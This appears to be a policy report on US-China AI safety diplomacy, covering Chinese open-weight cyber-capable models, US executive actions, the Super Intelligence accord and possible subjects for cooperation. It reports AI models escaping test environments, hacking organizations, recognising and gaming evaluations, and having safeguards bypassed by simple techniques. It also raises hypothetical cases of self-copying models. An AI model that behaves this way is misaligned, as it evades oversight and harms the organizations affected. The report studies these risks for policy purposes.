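The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out offensive operations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it helped "without pushback". The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores comparing them with Kimi K3 reflect ability, not what an ordinary customer could get a model to do. Because of how they had to host Kimi K3, the testers ran only some of their evaluations on it.

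### GLM-5.3 and the limits of a staged release

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it offered the model through its own services but held back the weights for about two weeks for further safety work. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described this as a limited release with trusted partners. Z.ai had also tested its systems on 269 open-source projects with Chinese security teams and found 2,436 vulnerabilities, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only 53 were public at launch, and the company notified the affected projects about the rest. Two weeks is very little time to fix thousands of flaws, many of them in software that volunteers maintain.

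The way GLM-5.3 was made is also a problem for regulators. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, much more training on practical tasks rather than training a new base model. It reported that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The first figure almost exactly matches what the US and UK testers found for GLM-5.2, so the second can probably be compared with Kimi K3's 32%. Another group with enough skill and compute could have improved GLM-5.2 in a similar way, and a check on new releases would not catch that. The draft's parameter threshold would not have caught GLM-5.3 either, because the model has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, although its ranking might have.

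Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but CAISI had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano et al. also acknowledge that defenders can use the model's cyber capabilities. The staged release gave some defenders a head start, but it did not produce safeguards that could withstand simple attacks.

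Since then, several companies have tried to limit what their models can do. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Tencent did the same with Hy4. Limiting a model's abilities is sounder than relying on refusals, because users can often strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves. Giving a model a skill it never learned is harder, though someone could still do it with further training. Alibaba went further and did not release the weights of its newest Qwen flagship.

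### Five ways to handle the next release

Beijing could continue as it does now, or add one or more of four restrictions. The table gives the author's assessment of each.

| Policy | Safety | Revenue | Foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Attackers get new abilities months after they appear at the frontier | Widest use, but foreign hosts take much of the income | Keeps goodwill; China may get the blame for a major attack |
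| Tests before release | Can catch a dangerous model while it is still possible to withhold it | A delay of days or weeks | Produces results that Beijing could share with Washington |
| Delayed release | Gives defenders time to fix flaws | Developer sells exclusive access in the meantime | Low cost if the delay is short and predictable |
| Trusted access | Defenders benefit first, and fewer attackers get the model | Fewer customers, who may pay more | Beijing must choose which foreigners to trust |
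| Weights stay closed above a capability threshold | Strongest protection, until someone else publishes an equal model | Takes away the startups' main route to foreign users | Reassures Washington; disappoints developing countries |

A test would be useful only if the testers first tried to remove the model's safeguards, as an attacker would. They would also have to judge how much further training could add to the model's capabilities, given what Z.ai achieved with an existing base model. The filing system is currently a poor place for such a test because it may not cover the publication of weights.

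The value of a delay depends on its length. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have about that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar tool. A two-week delay would hardly change this head start, but a three-month delay would extend it by around half.

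Trusted access would be hardest to arrange across borders. Much of the software that needs fixing is American, so a Chinese program that admitted only Chinese companies would leave out many of the people best placed to fix it. Keeping models closed above a capability threshold would work only while no developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. But most of the strongest open models are currently Chinese, so Beijing's decision would matter more than any other government's.

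The best combination would be to test models before release, delay release according to the results, and keep models that fail badly closed. This is close to Chen Bing's three tiers, so Beijing could present it as a Chinese idea. Developers could still release most models openly, and the burden on those with harmless models would be very small.

### Will Beijing close its best models?

People who expect China to close off its open-weight models can point to the summer's consultations, the legal scholars' proposals and Alibaba's latest release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of a model as capable as Kimi K3. Thorbecke takes a middle position in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can.

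Webster thinks such predictions have little basis and that foreigners may expect Chinese officials to think like American safety researchers. Officials already monitor the platforms where anyone could reach a large audience, so they probably do not fear that dissidents will use open models. China was also vulnerable to hackers before these models existed, and an attacker still needs skill and expensive hardware to use a model well. If a model could help make a biological weapon, Beijing could require the developer to remove dangerous training data instead of banning release. American companies will probably run into the worst problems first, which would give China time to stop its own next release.

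That last argument is weaker than the others because the lag is only a few months, and stopping the next release does not affect weights already in circulation. An American laboratory might also discover a danger and not disclose it.

Webster wrote in August, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights and before the October draft. The draft mostly supports him, because officials proposed automatic licenses for open release after considering a block on foreign downloads. Concordia AI (2026) likewise headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight". Alibaba's decision is ambiguous evidence, because the company sells cloud services and can earn more from a closed model. Webster gives this as the most likely reason it kept an earlier flagship closed.

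Beijing will probably keep most models open and reserve the power to stop a few. There is perhaps a 20% chance that it formally bars the open release of general-purpose models above some level of capability by the end of 2027 without a major accident first. It would most likely do this by reading the prohibition on malicious code broadly, so the final wording of that entry will be better evidence of its intentions than another speech in favor of openness. Another sign of tighter control would be if a company that depends on open release, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, announced a flagship model and then waited weeks for its automatic license.

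### The American debate over Chinese models

Some American politicians also want fewer Chinese open-weight models in circulation. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which a multibillion-dollar program removed from American telecommunications networks. Lawfare reports that seven senators cited that program when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models, and that an annual defense bill ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. By July, according to Cheung and Wang, discussion in Washington had moved toward banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that name the country.

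Developers choose Chinese models largely for their price. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price down toward the cost of computing. American developers release open models too irregularly for customers to plan around them. The paper also cites tests that found Chinese models far easier to hijack than American ones. It proposes letting American laboratories cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they publish open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

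A ban on using Chinese models in sensitive systems could protect those systems from hidden flaws, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same weights. It could also weaken one of Beijing's reasons for keeping its best models open, since Chinese developers would have fewer American customers to lose. This effect would probably be small as long as the ban covered only government work and critical infrastructure, because most companies that use Chinese models could keep using them.

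## What Washington can commit to

An American president can commit government agencies to an agreement with China but has much less control over the companies that build frontier models. Those companies voluntarily let officials test their models. If one decided to release a dangerous model to Americans, no agency would have clear legal power to stop it.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of Trump's main order on frontier models, after inviting AI executives to the signing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes in the signed version. The draft gave the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, which some industry officials wanted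 to cut to 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, directs security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

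A company can ask for this decision while still developing a model. If the model is covered, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Because this first release is limited to partners, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

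The company can skip any of these steps. The order bars using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or clearance, although a later order or an act of Congress could create one. The process covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at cyberattacks but could help someone make a biological weapon. Because early access is tied to a planned release, a company could keep using a dangerous model internally without ever triggering the early-access period.

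The secrecy would be awkward in talks with Beijing. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask how capable a model must be before the NSA designates it, and Bessent probably could not answer without revealing classified information.

China's compulsory filing system has nearly the opposite strengths. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese labs have so many compliance duties that they do little voluntary testing for frontier risks, while lightly regulated American labs have put much more effort into it.

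### What has changed since June

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalized the voluntary framework, but it did not publish the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the text was still secret on 10 September. The reviews went ahead anyway under the Commerce Department's management and had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

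On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
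- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord followed incidents in which models from three of the signatories got out of their test environments. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

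A company that ignored the accord could still get into legal trouble. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that regulators or private parties could sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company had misled investors. This risk gives companies a reason to be truthful about their safety work, but it does not let the government block a release.

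At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies in the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also reports that they aim to have their board committees meet by that date.

The next decisions belong to a task force whose leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work, until about 12 February. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*,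 2026). Clayton has said it will also consider what Congress might do (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*).

The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but there is perhaps only a 20% chance that federal law will require pre-release testing by the end of 2027.

### Which agencies have the expertise and which have the authority

The table combines the June order with Asia Society's map of the American bureaucracy.

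| Body | Relevant expertise | Authority over frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Economic policy; only a small staff for AI | Leads the talks with China; forms a clearinghouse for software flaws under the June order |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The government's largest group of frontier model testers | Tests models by agreement; cannot license or block them |
| Commerce's export control officials | Controlled technology | Can restrict foreigners' access to a model |
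| NSA | Classified knowledge of hacking and cyber defense | Decides which models are "covered" |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of network defense | Helped draft the June order; must be consulted on the framework |
| State Department | Diplomacy and arms control | Can negotiate, but has no role in testing or release |
| Energy Department, including its nuclear security agency | Classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks | None over release |

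Bessent has the president's trust but will have to borrow experts from other agencies. The NSA's officers know the most about AI-assisted hacking, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to join early talks with China. The Energy Department may have more to offer than its low profile suggests, because its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. If the talks move on to nuclear weapons knowledge, its staff would probably need to take part.

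CAISI would be the natural choice for an exchange of testing methods. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Five companies have testing agreements with it, including Microsoft, which did not sign the September accord. Meta signed the accord but has no testing agreement with CAISI.

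The center is politically vulnerable. In April the White House forced out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could easily reorganize or close it.

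In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the executive order. CAISI has since released findings on the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so the pause either ended or did not apply to Chinese models. Publishing only critical assessments of Chinese products would make CAISI less credible to Beijing as a partner. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

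### What the government could deliver today

The president could make some commitments without any company's consent. He could order CAISI to share testing methods with Chinese experts, once the security agencies had removed anything classified. As commander in chief, he could also order the armed forces to keep humans involved in decisions that use AI.

A promise to report incidents is harder to keep. Under the accord, a company's auditors report to its board, and nothing requires the board to tell the government. Washington could therefore fail to warn Beijing about an incident because no one had told US officials about it.

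If Washington promised to test every American frontier model, one company's refusal to cooperate would put the United States in breach. Companies do have reasons to cooperate, including government contracts and public trust.

Export controls are the main exception to this voluntary approach. According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department used them earlier in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. But officials could not use export controls to stop a company from training a model or offering it to Americans.

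In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Another president could restore the reporting requirement, but a limit on training would almost certainly need a new law.

### Trump, Congress and the Nvidia affair

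Trump's views on AI rules leave a little room for a deal. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation, Euronews reported, but he has accepted voluntary testing, outside audits and talks with China. He has called fears about AI a "hoax". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that at the signing he described AI as a contest with "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place.

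His advisers disagree about how much oversight is wise. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who helps lead the task force, worry about slowing development. Bessent runs the talks with China, which helps, but he would need Michael's department to carry out any military promise.

Many members of Congress distrust China, as the campaign to remove Chinese models from government systems shows. Lawmakers cannot stop a president from talking to Beijing, but they control federal spending. Since 2011 they have used spending bills to bar NASA from working directly with China without special approval, and they could do the same to CAISI.

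Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, and the new Congress meets in January. AI data centers were an issue in the campaign. Their victory probably improves the prospects for domestic AI rules more than for an agreement with China, because both parties compete to look tough on Beijing.

The scandal at Nvidia has intensified that competition. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Jensen Huang, who sat beside Trump at the signing of the accord, resigned as chief executive after revelations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia also faced scrutiny over the alleged smuggling of advanced chips to China. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore correctly predicted that the scandal would not dominate the Shenzhen meeting. The scandal could do more damage in Congress, where opponents of any technical exchange can now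 cite it as a warning about Chinese espionage.

### Legal forms and how long they last

| Form | What it requires | How a successor can drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | The two leaders' approval | Ignore it |
| Memorandum of understanding | Officials' signatures; usually not legally binding | Stop applying it, or let it expire |
| Executive agreement | The president's approval, within powers that the Constitution or Congress provides; binding under international law | Withdraw under its terms, normally without a vote |
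| Treaty | Consent from two-thirds of the senators present | Withdraw under its terms; presidents have done so without a Senate vote |

The September commitments are even less formal than a joint statement, since the American version is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The summit's trade promises are much more specific than its AI promises. China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

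A memorandum would suit the incident channel best. It could name the offices at each end and set deadlines, and it would not need a vote in Congress. The US and Chinese militaries also plan to use a memorandum for crisis communication.

An executive agreement would carry more legal weight, but a later president can still withdraw from it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. A 1961 arms control law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress, rather than the president's approval alone, for any obligation that would limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. A binding cap on military AI might well fall under this law.

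A treaty would need up to 67 votes in the Senate, and neither party has close to that many seats. Senate approval would not guarantee that the treaty lasts. The Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without asking the Senate again. A treaty that limited private companies would probably also need a separate law to make them comply. That law might outlast the treaty, since a president cannot repeal a law.

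### Why the Geneva channel lapsed

The Geneva talks of May 2024 show how easily an informal arrangement can disappear. A senior official from Biden's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American delegation. The two governments held no second session in Biden's remaining eight months in office. Neither the channel nor the envoy's position survived Trump's return, and there was no agreement that he would have had to renounce.

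Asia Society blames the talks' reliance on diplomats and White House generalists, which left no technical agency with a continuing project with a Chinese partner. Julian Gewirtz, the National Security Council's senior director for China under Biden, told ChinaTalk that the new administration did not want the talks and that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety.

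Gewirtz's explanation fits the timing better, because technical staff could not have continued the talks against the president's wishes. But working contacts between testers might have helped the governments restart talks sooner once Trump's team changed its mind. Gewirtz thinks it did so because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model convinced officials in spring 2026 that the danger had already arrived.

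The current AI Dialogue has a stronger sponsor in Bessent than the Geneva talks had, but like them it depends on a few senior people and has no published schedule of further rounds. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory were running regular exchanges by then, the next president would have to cancel useful work to end them, whereas the Dialogue could lapse if nobody scheduled another meeting.

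### Why limited deals may be easier for Trump than for Biden

Trump may be able to offer China more than Biden could, despite his dislike of regulation. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in the AFP article carried by The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI. Trump said in September that the United States was a year or more ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A president who believes his country is that far ahead is less likely to see exchanging safety tests as a dangerous concession.

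Trump's standing with Republicans also protects him. Many of them would have attacked Biden for sharing testing methods with China, but they risk more by opposing the leader of their own party. Trump has already approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China over the objections of security hawks. But Paul Triolo warned in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that better relations depend on both presidents restraining hardliners at home.

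This argument is convincing for talks, notifications and exchanges of testing methods, which require the United States to give up little. It is much weaker for limits on development. If Trump believes that the winner takes everything and that America is winning, he has little reason to slow down. Chan himself considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. A strong new release from DeepSeek or Alibaba could also quickly weaken Trump's confidence and make even a modest exchange look risky in Washington.

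## Choosing subjects that both governments can accept

Trump and Xi are likely to approve only modest agreements in the near future, so negotiators need subjects on which even a modest agreement would be useful. The best subjects let each government benefit without having to trust the other.

### What makes a subject workable

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain why a country might share technology with a rival. Both sides gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons.

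Similar reasoning suggests five tests for a subject in the AI Dialogue:

- Both countries would suffer from the harm.
- Working on it together would not make the other side's AI much more capable.
- Neither side would have to reveal important secrets.
- Each government has people who understand the subject and can act on the results.
- The work would be worth doing even if the other side cheated.

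Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance. It could help the country that is behind catch up. It could expose sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's networks. And a partner could abuse its access, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

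The paper then compares four areas of work. Its authors judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on research into verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, such as safety procedures and reporting standards. They consider model evaluation and shared infrastructure harder, but do not advise governments to avoid them. They do not rank the areas within each pair or compare the benefits of the four.

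Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices need not fall in the harder group, because an agreement on what a good test report should contain would be a protocol. The dangers are greater if American and Chinese engineers test a model together.

Five possible subjects compare roughly as follows:

| Subject | Shared harm | Capability passed on | Secrets exposed | Counterparts | Value if the other side cheats |
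|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | High | Little | Some, about networks and intelligence sources | Police and cyber agencies, which do not lead the talks | High for each country's own controls |
| Testing methods | High | Little for procedures, more for advanced techniques | Few, if each side chooses carefully | Good testers on both sides; the Chinese ones lack authority | Fairly high |
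| Definitions of risk | Indirect | None | Almost none | Standards bodies | Moderate |
| Biological safeguards | Very high | Dangerous if talks cover how to make pathogens | Some | Scientists, but no obvious officials | High |
| Joint exercises | High | Almost none | Crisis procedures | Security agencies would have to attend | Moderate |

### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

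Washington raised this subject first, when Bessent called for AI protocols in May. Even McGuire, who expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith, accepts that both countries would be in danger if a terrorist used AI to develop a biological weapon.

The two governments already cooperate against some kinds of crime. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that joint work on drugs and online fraud had produced results, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This work could extend to AI misuse. Suppose a gang uses an American chatbot to write ransomware, loses its account, and moves to a Chinese service. The American company knows how the gang disguised its requests and paid for access. If the governments passed this information on, the Chinese company could recognize the gang without seeing the ransomware. The United States would lose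 little if Beijing ignored the warning, and could still use any warnings Beijing sent in return.

However, the exchange should exclude users' identities. China has put exiled Uyghur activists on its terrorism list, and it could use a channel about misuse to look for dissidents.

Open-weight models are a harder subject, because their developers have no user accounts to close. McGuire says the two countries share an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so such a rule would mainly restrict Chinese companies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warned in May that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Beijing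 would more easily accept something like the "negative list" that the Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed.

Bessent made this conversation harder on 20 November by saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). That claim is too broad. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July, OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models compromised three other organizations.

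Limiting the subject to "non-state actors" makes it acceptable to both governments because it excludes their own hackers, but it also excludes much of the danger. McGuire thinks Chinese AI-enabled cyberattacks and intelligence operations may soon be the largest threat to American national security. The line between state and private hackers is also not always clear. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking for Chinese security agencies.

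### Exchanging methods for testing models

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the AI Dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His most concrete proposal was an exchange of testing practices. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

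Testers who measure how far a model gets in a simulated attack could share only part of their work with a rival.

| Item | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Yes | The other side can copy a sound method, such as how many attempts to allow |
| Thresholds | Yes, unless classified | Each side learns which scores make the other add safeguards or delay a release |
| Summary results | Yes | They show how serious a danger is without showing how to cause it |
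| Model weights | No | The recipient would have the model itself |
| Exploits | No | They are working tools for attacking real systems |
| Dangerous test questions | No | They can teach an attacker what to ask, and developers could train models to pass |

CAISI and the British institute showed with Kimi K3 that testers can publish scores without publishing a working attack.

Some techniques fall between these categories. Testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, since an attacker would do the same. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and that some developers later built it into their models' standing instructions. A Chinese laboratory could use a newer American technique in the same way. Even a harmless-looking scoring system could help someone trying to build a dangerous capability, who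 could use it to measure their progress.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested safer topics at a Brookings event on 6 October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He wanted experts to discuss how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, how to test systems that behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes that contain a model.

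Both countries need help with these problems. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. The German Marshall Fund lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot that acted outside the intended limits of their tests. A better sandbox would not give either country a stronger weapon. Testers should still be careful about revealing exactly how they catch deception, because a developer could train a model to avoid those signs.

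One side might also listen and contribute nothing. McGuire says the Americans sent leading technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. The same approach would suit testing. Each side could bring one testing method to a meeting, then decide whether to bring another.

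Beijing would find it harder than Washington to detect false results. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and repeat a Chinese test. Chinese testers can run some tests on a public American model over the internet, but they cannot examine its weights or repeat a test on an unreleased version. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably doubt a summary from CAISI.

Trump could also limit the exchange. In September he said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," CBS News reported. Bessent's plan can meet that objection if it covers methods and not models. Government-backed testers from both countries have perhaps a 55% chance of holding at least one official exchange by the end of 2027, and about a 2% chance of jointly testing an unreleased frontier model by then.

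### Shared definitions of risk

In May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, proposed a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen suggests why such a dialogue is necessary. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits on AI would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

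The International AI Safety Report offers a neutral starting point. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, cited the report in an essay on relations with America. The 2026 edition lists China on its expert panel but not the United States, which took part in the 2024 interim edition. American officials could still use the report's categories without endorsing the whole document.

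Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, but warn that governments and companies use international standards to advance their own interests. Cai said China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk frameworks that the United States defined alone. A fairer method would be to have experts from each country classify the same ten cases and then compare answers. They would learn more from disagreeing over specific cases than from agreeing on the phrase "loss of control". The cases might include a model that copies itself to another server during a test and an agent that deletes a company's records because it misunderstood an instruction.

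A shared list of definitions would make test results easier to compare and warnings less likely to confuse their recipients, though it would not prevent any harm by itself.

### Biological safeguards

An engineered disease could spread to both countries no matter who released it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

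A pathogen made with AI's help could harm both countries, but talks about this risk could also spread dangerous knowledge. If experts discussed which steps of making a pathogen AI helps with most, they could end up writing a guide for terrorists. It would be safer for them to discuss barriers, such as having companies that make DNA to order check each request against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the buyer is. A terrorist turned away by an American company could try a Chinese one, so both countries gain if their companies' checks are similar. American checks would still stop some buyers if Chinese companies did theirs badly.

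Chinese and American scientists have cooperated on biosecurity before. In 2021, Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists. Finding officials to continue the work would be harder. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has made biology politically sensitive, and Chinese government-backed AI testers have so far worked more on hacking than on biological risks. A low-profile meeting of scientists about DNA orders is therefore more realistic than an official working group on AI and pathogens.

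### Joint exercises

Xiao also suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. In a typical exercise, officials respond to an invented emergency. For example, an AI agent on rented servers in Singapore might start shutting down ports in both countries, and neither government would know who launched it. The organizers would reveal new facts every half hour, and the officials would decide whom to call, what to say and which networks to disconnect. In a parallel exercise, each government works through the same scenario separately and later chooses what to share.

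Such an exercise addresses one of Xiao's main worries, that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. It would not make anyone's AI more capable. But it could reveal how quickly a government notices an attack and which networks it protects first, so the parallel version is the better place to start.

Either side could also fake its response to mislead the other. Its officials would still learn about their own weaknesses, for example that nobody has the authority to make the first call. This requires the people who would handle a real emergency to take part, so an exercise for trade officials alone would be of little use.

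### What the two human-control pledges promise

Both governments announced the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons in similar words. The Chinese version, which the state broadcaster CCTV repeated this October, also contains a promise to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way. The published wording does not ban AI from nuclear command and control systems, although Bucknall and colleagues write that the leaders agreed to that too. A military could follow the pledge and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response.

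The Shenzhen pledge is much less clear. In one CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent described it in three ways, as The Straits Times and Frudd report:

| Bessent's words | What they would seem to cover |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every decision, however small |
| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions, from start to finish |
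| No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of a large operation |

These rules would have different effects in a war. A ship's defense system that shoots down missiles automatically would break the first rule but probably not the others. A commander who launched a large swarm of drones that then chose their own targets would obey the third rule but perhaps not the second.

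Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day but did not explain them. The Chinese account's call for human control of AI is too general to help choose between the three versions.

The word "major" leaves out an unknown number of cases. An invasion is certainly major, but officials could disagree about a strike on a single ship or a cyberattack on a power grid. "Involved" is weaker than "control", the word used for nuclear weapons, because a general who approved the plan a week earlier might count as involved.

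In September, CNN reported that US forces on a sea patrol had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. According to CCTV's account, an officer reviewed the report just before the operation and discovered that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. People were involved throughout but nearly acted on the chatbot's mistake, so a useful pledge would require the person in charge to know which information came from AI and to have enough time to check it.

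Neither military has to change much to comply with the pledge as Bessent described it. On 30 September the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human responsibility and judgment in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

Outsiders cannot check either pledge directly, because they cannot see whether a person or a program approved an attack. Each leader already has a strong reason not to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the nuclear pledge is still worth something, though it probably changes little. The temptation to cheat on the conventional pledge is greater, because a faster decision can win a battle.

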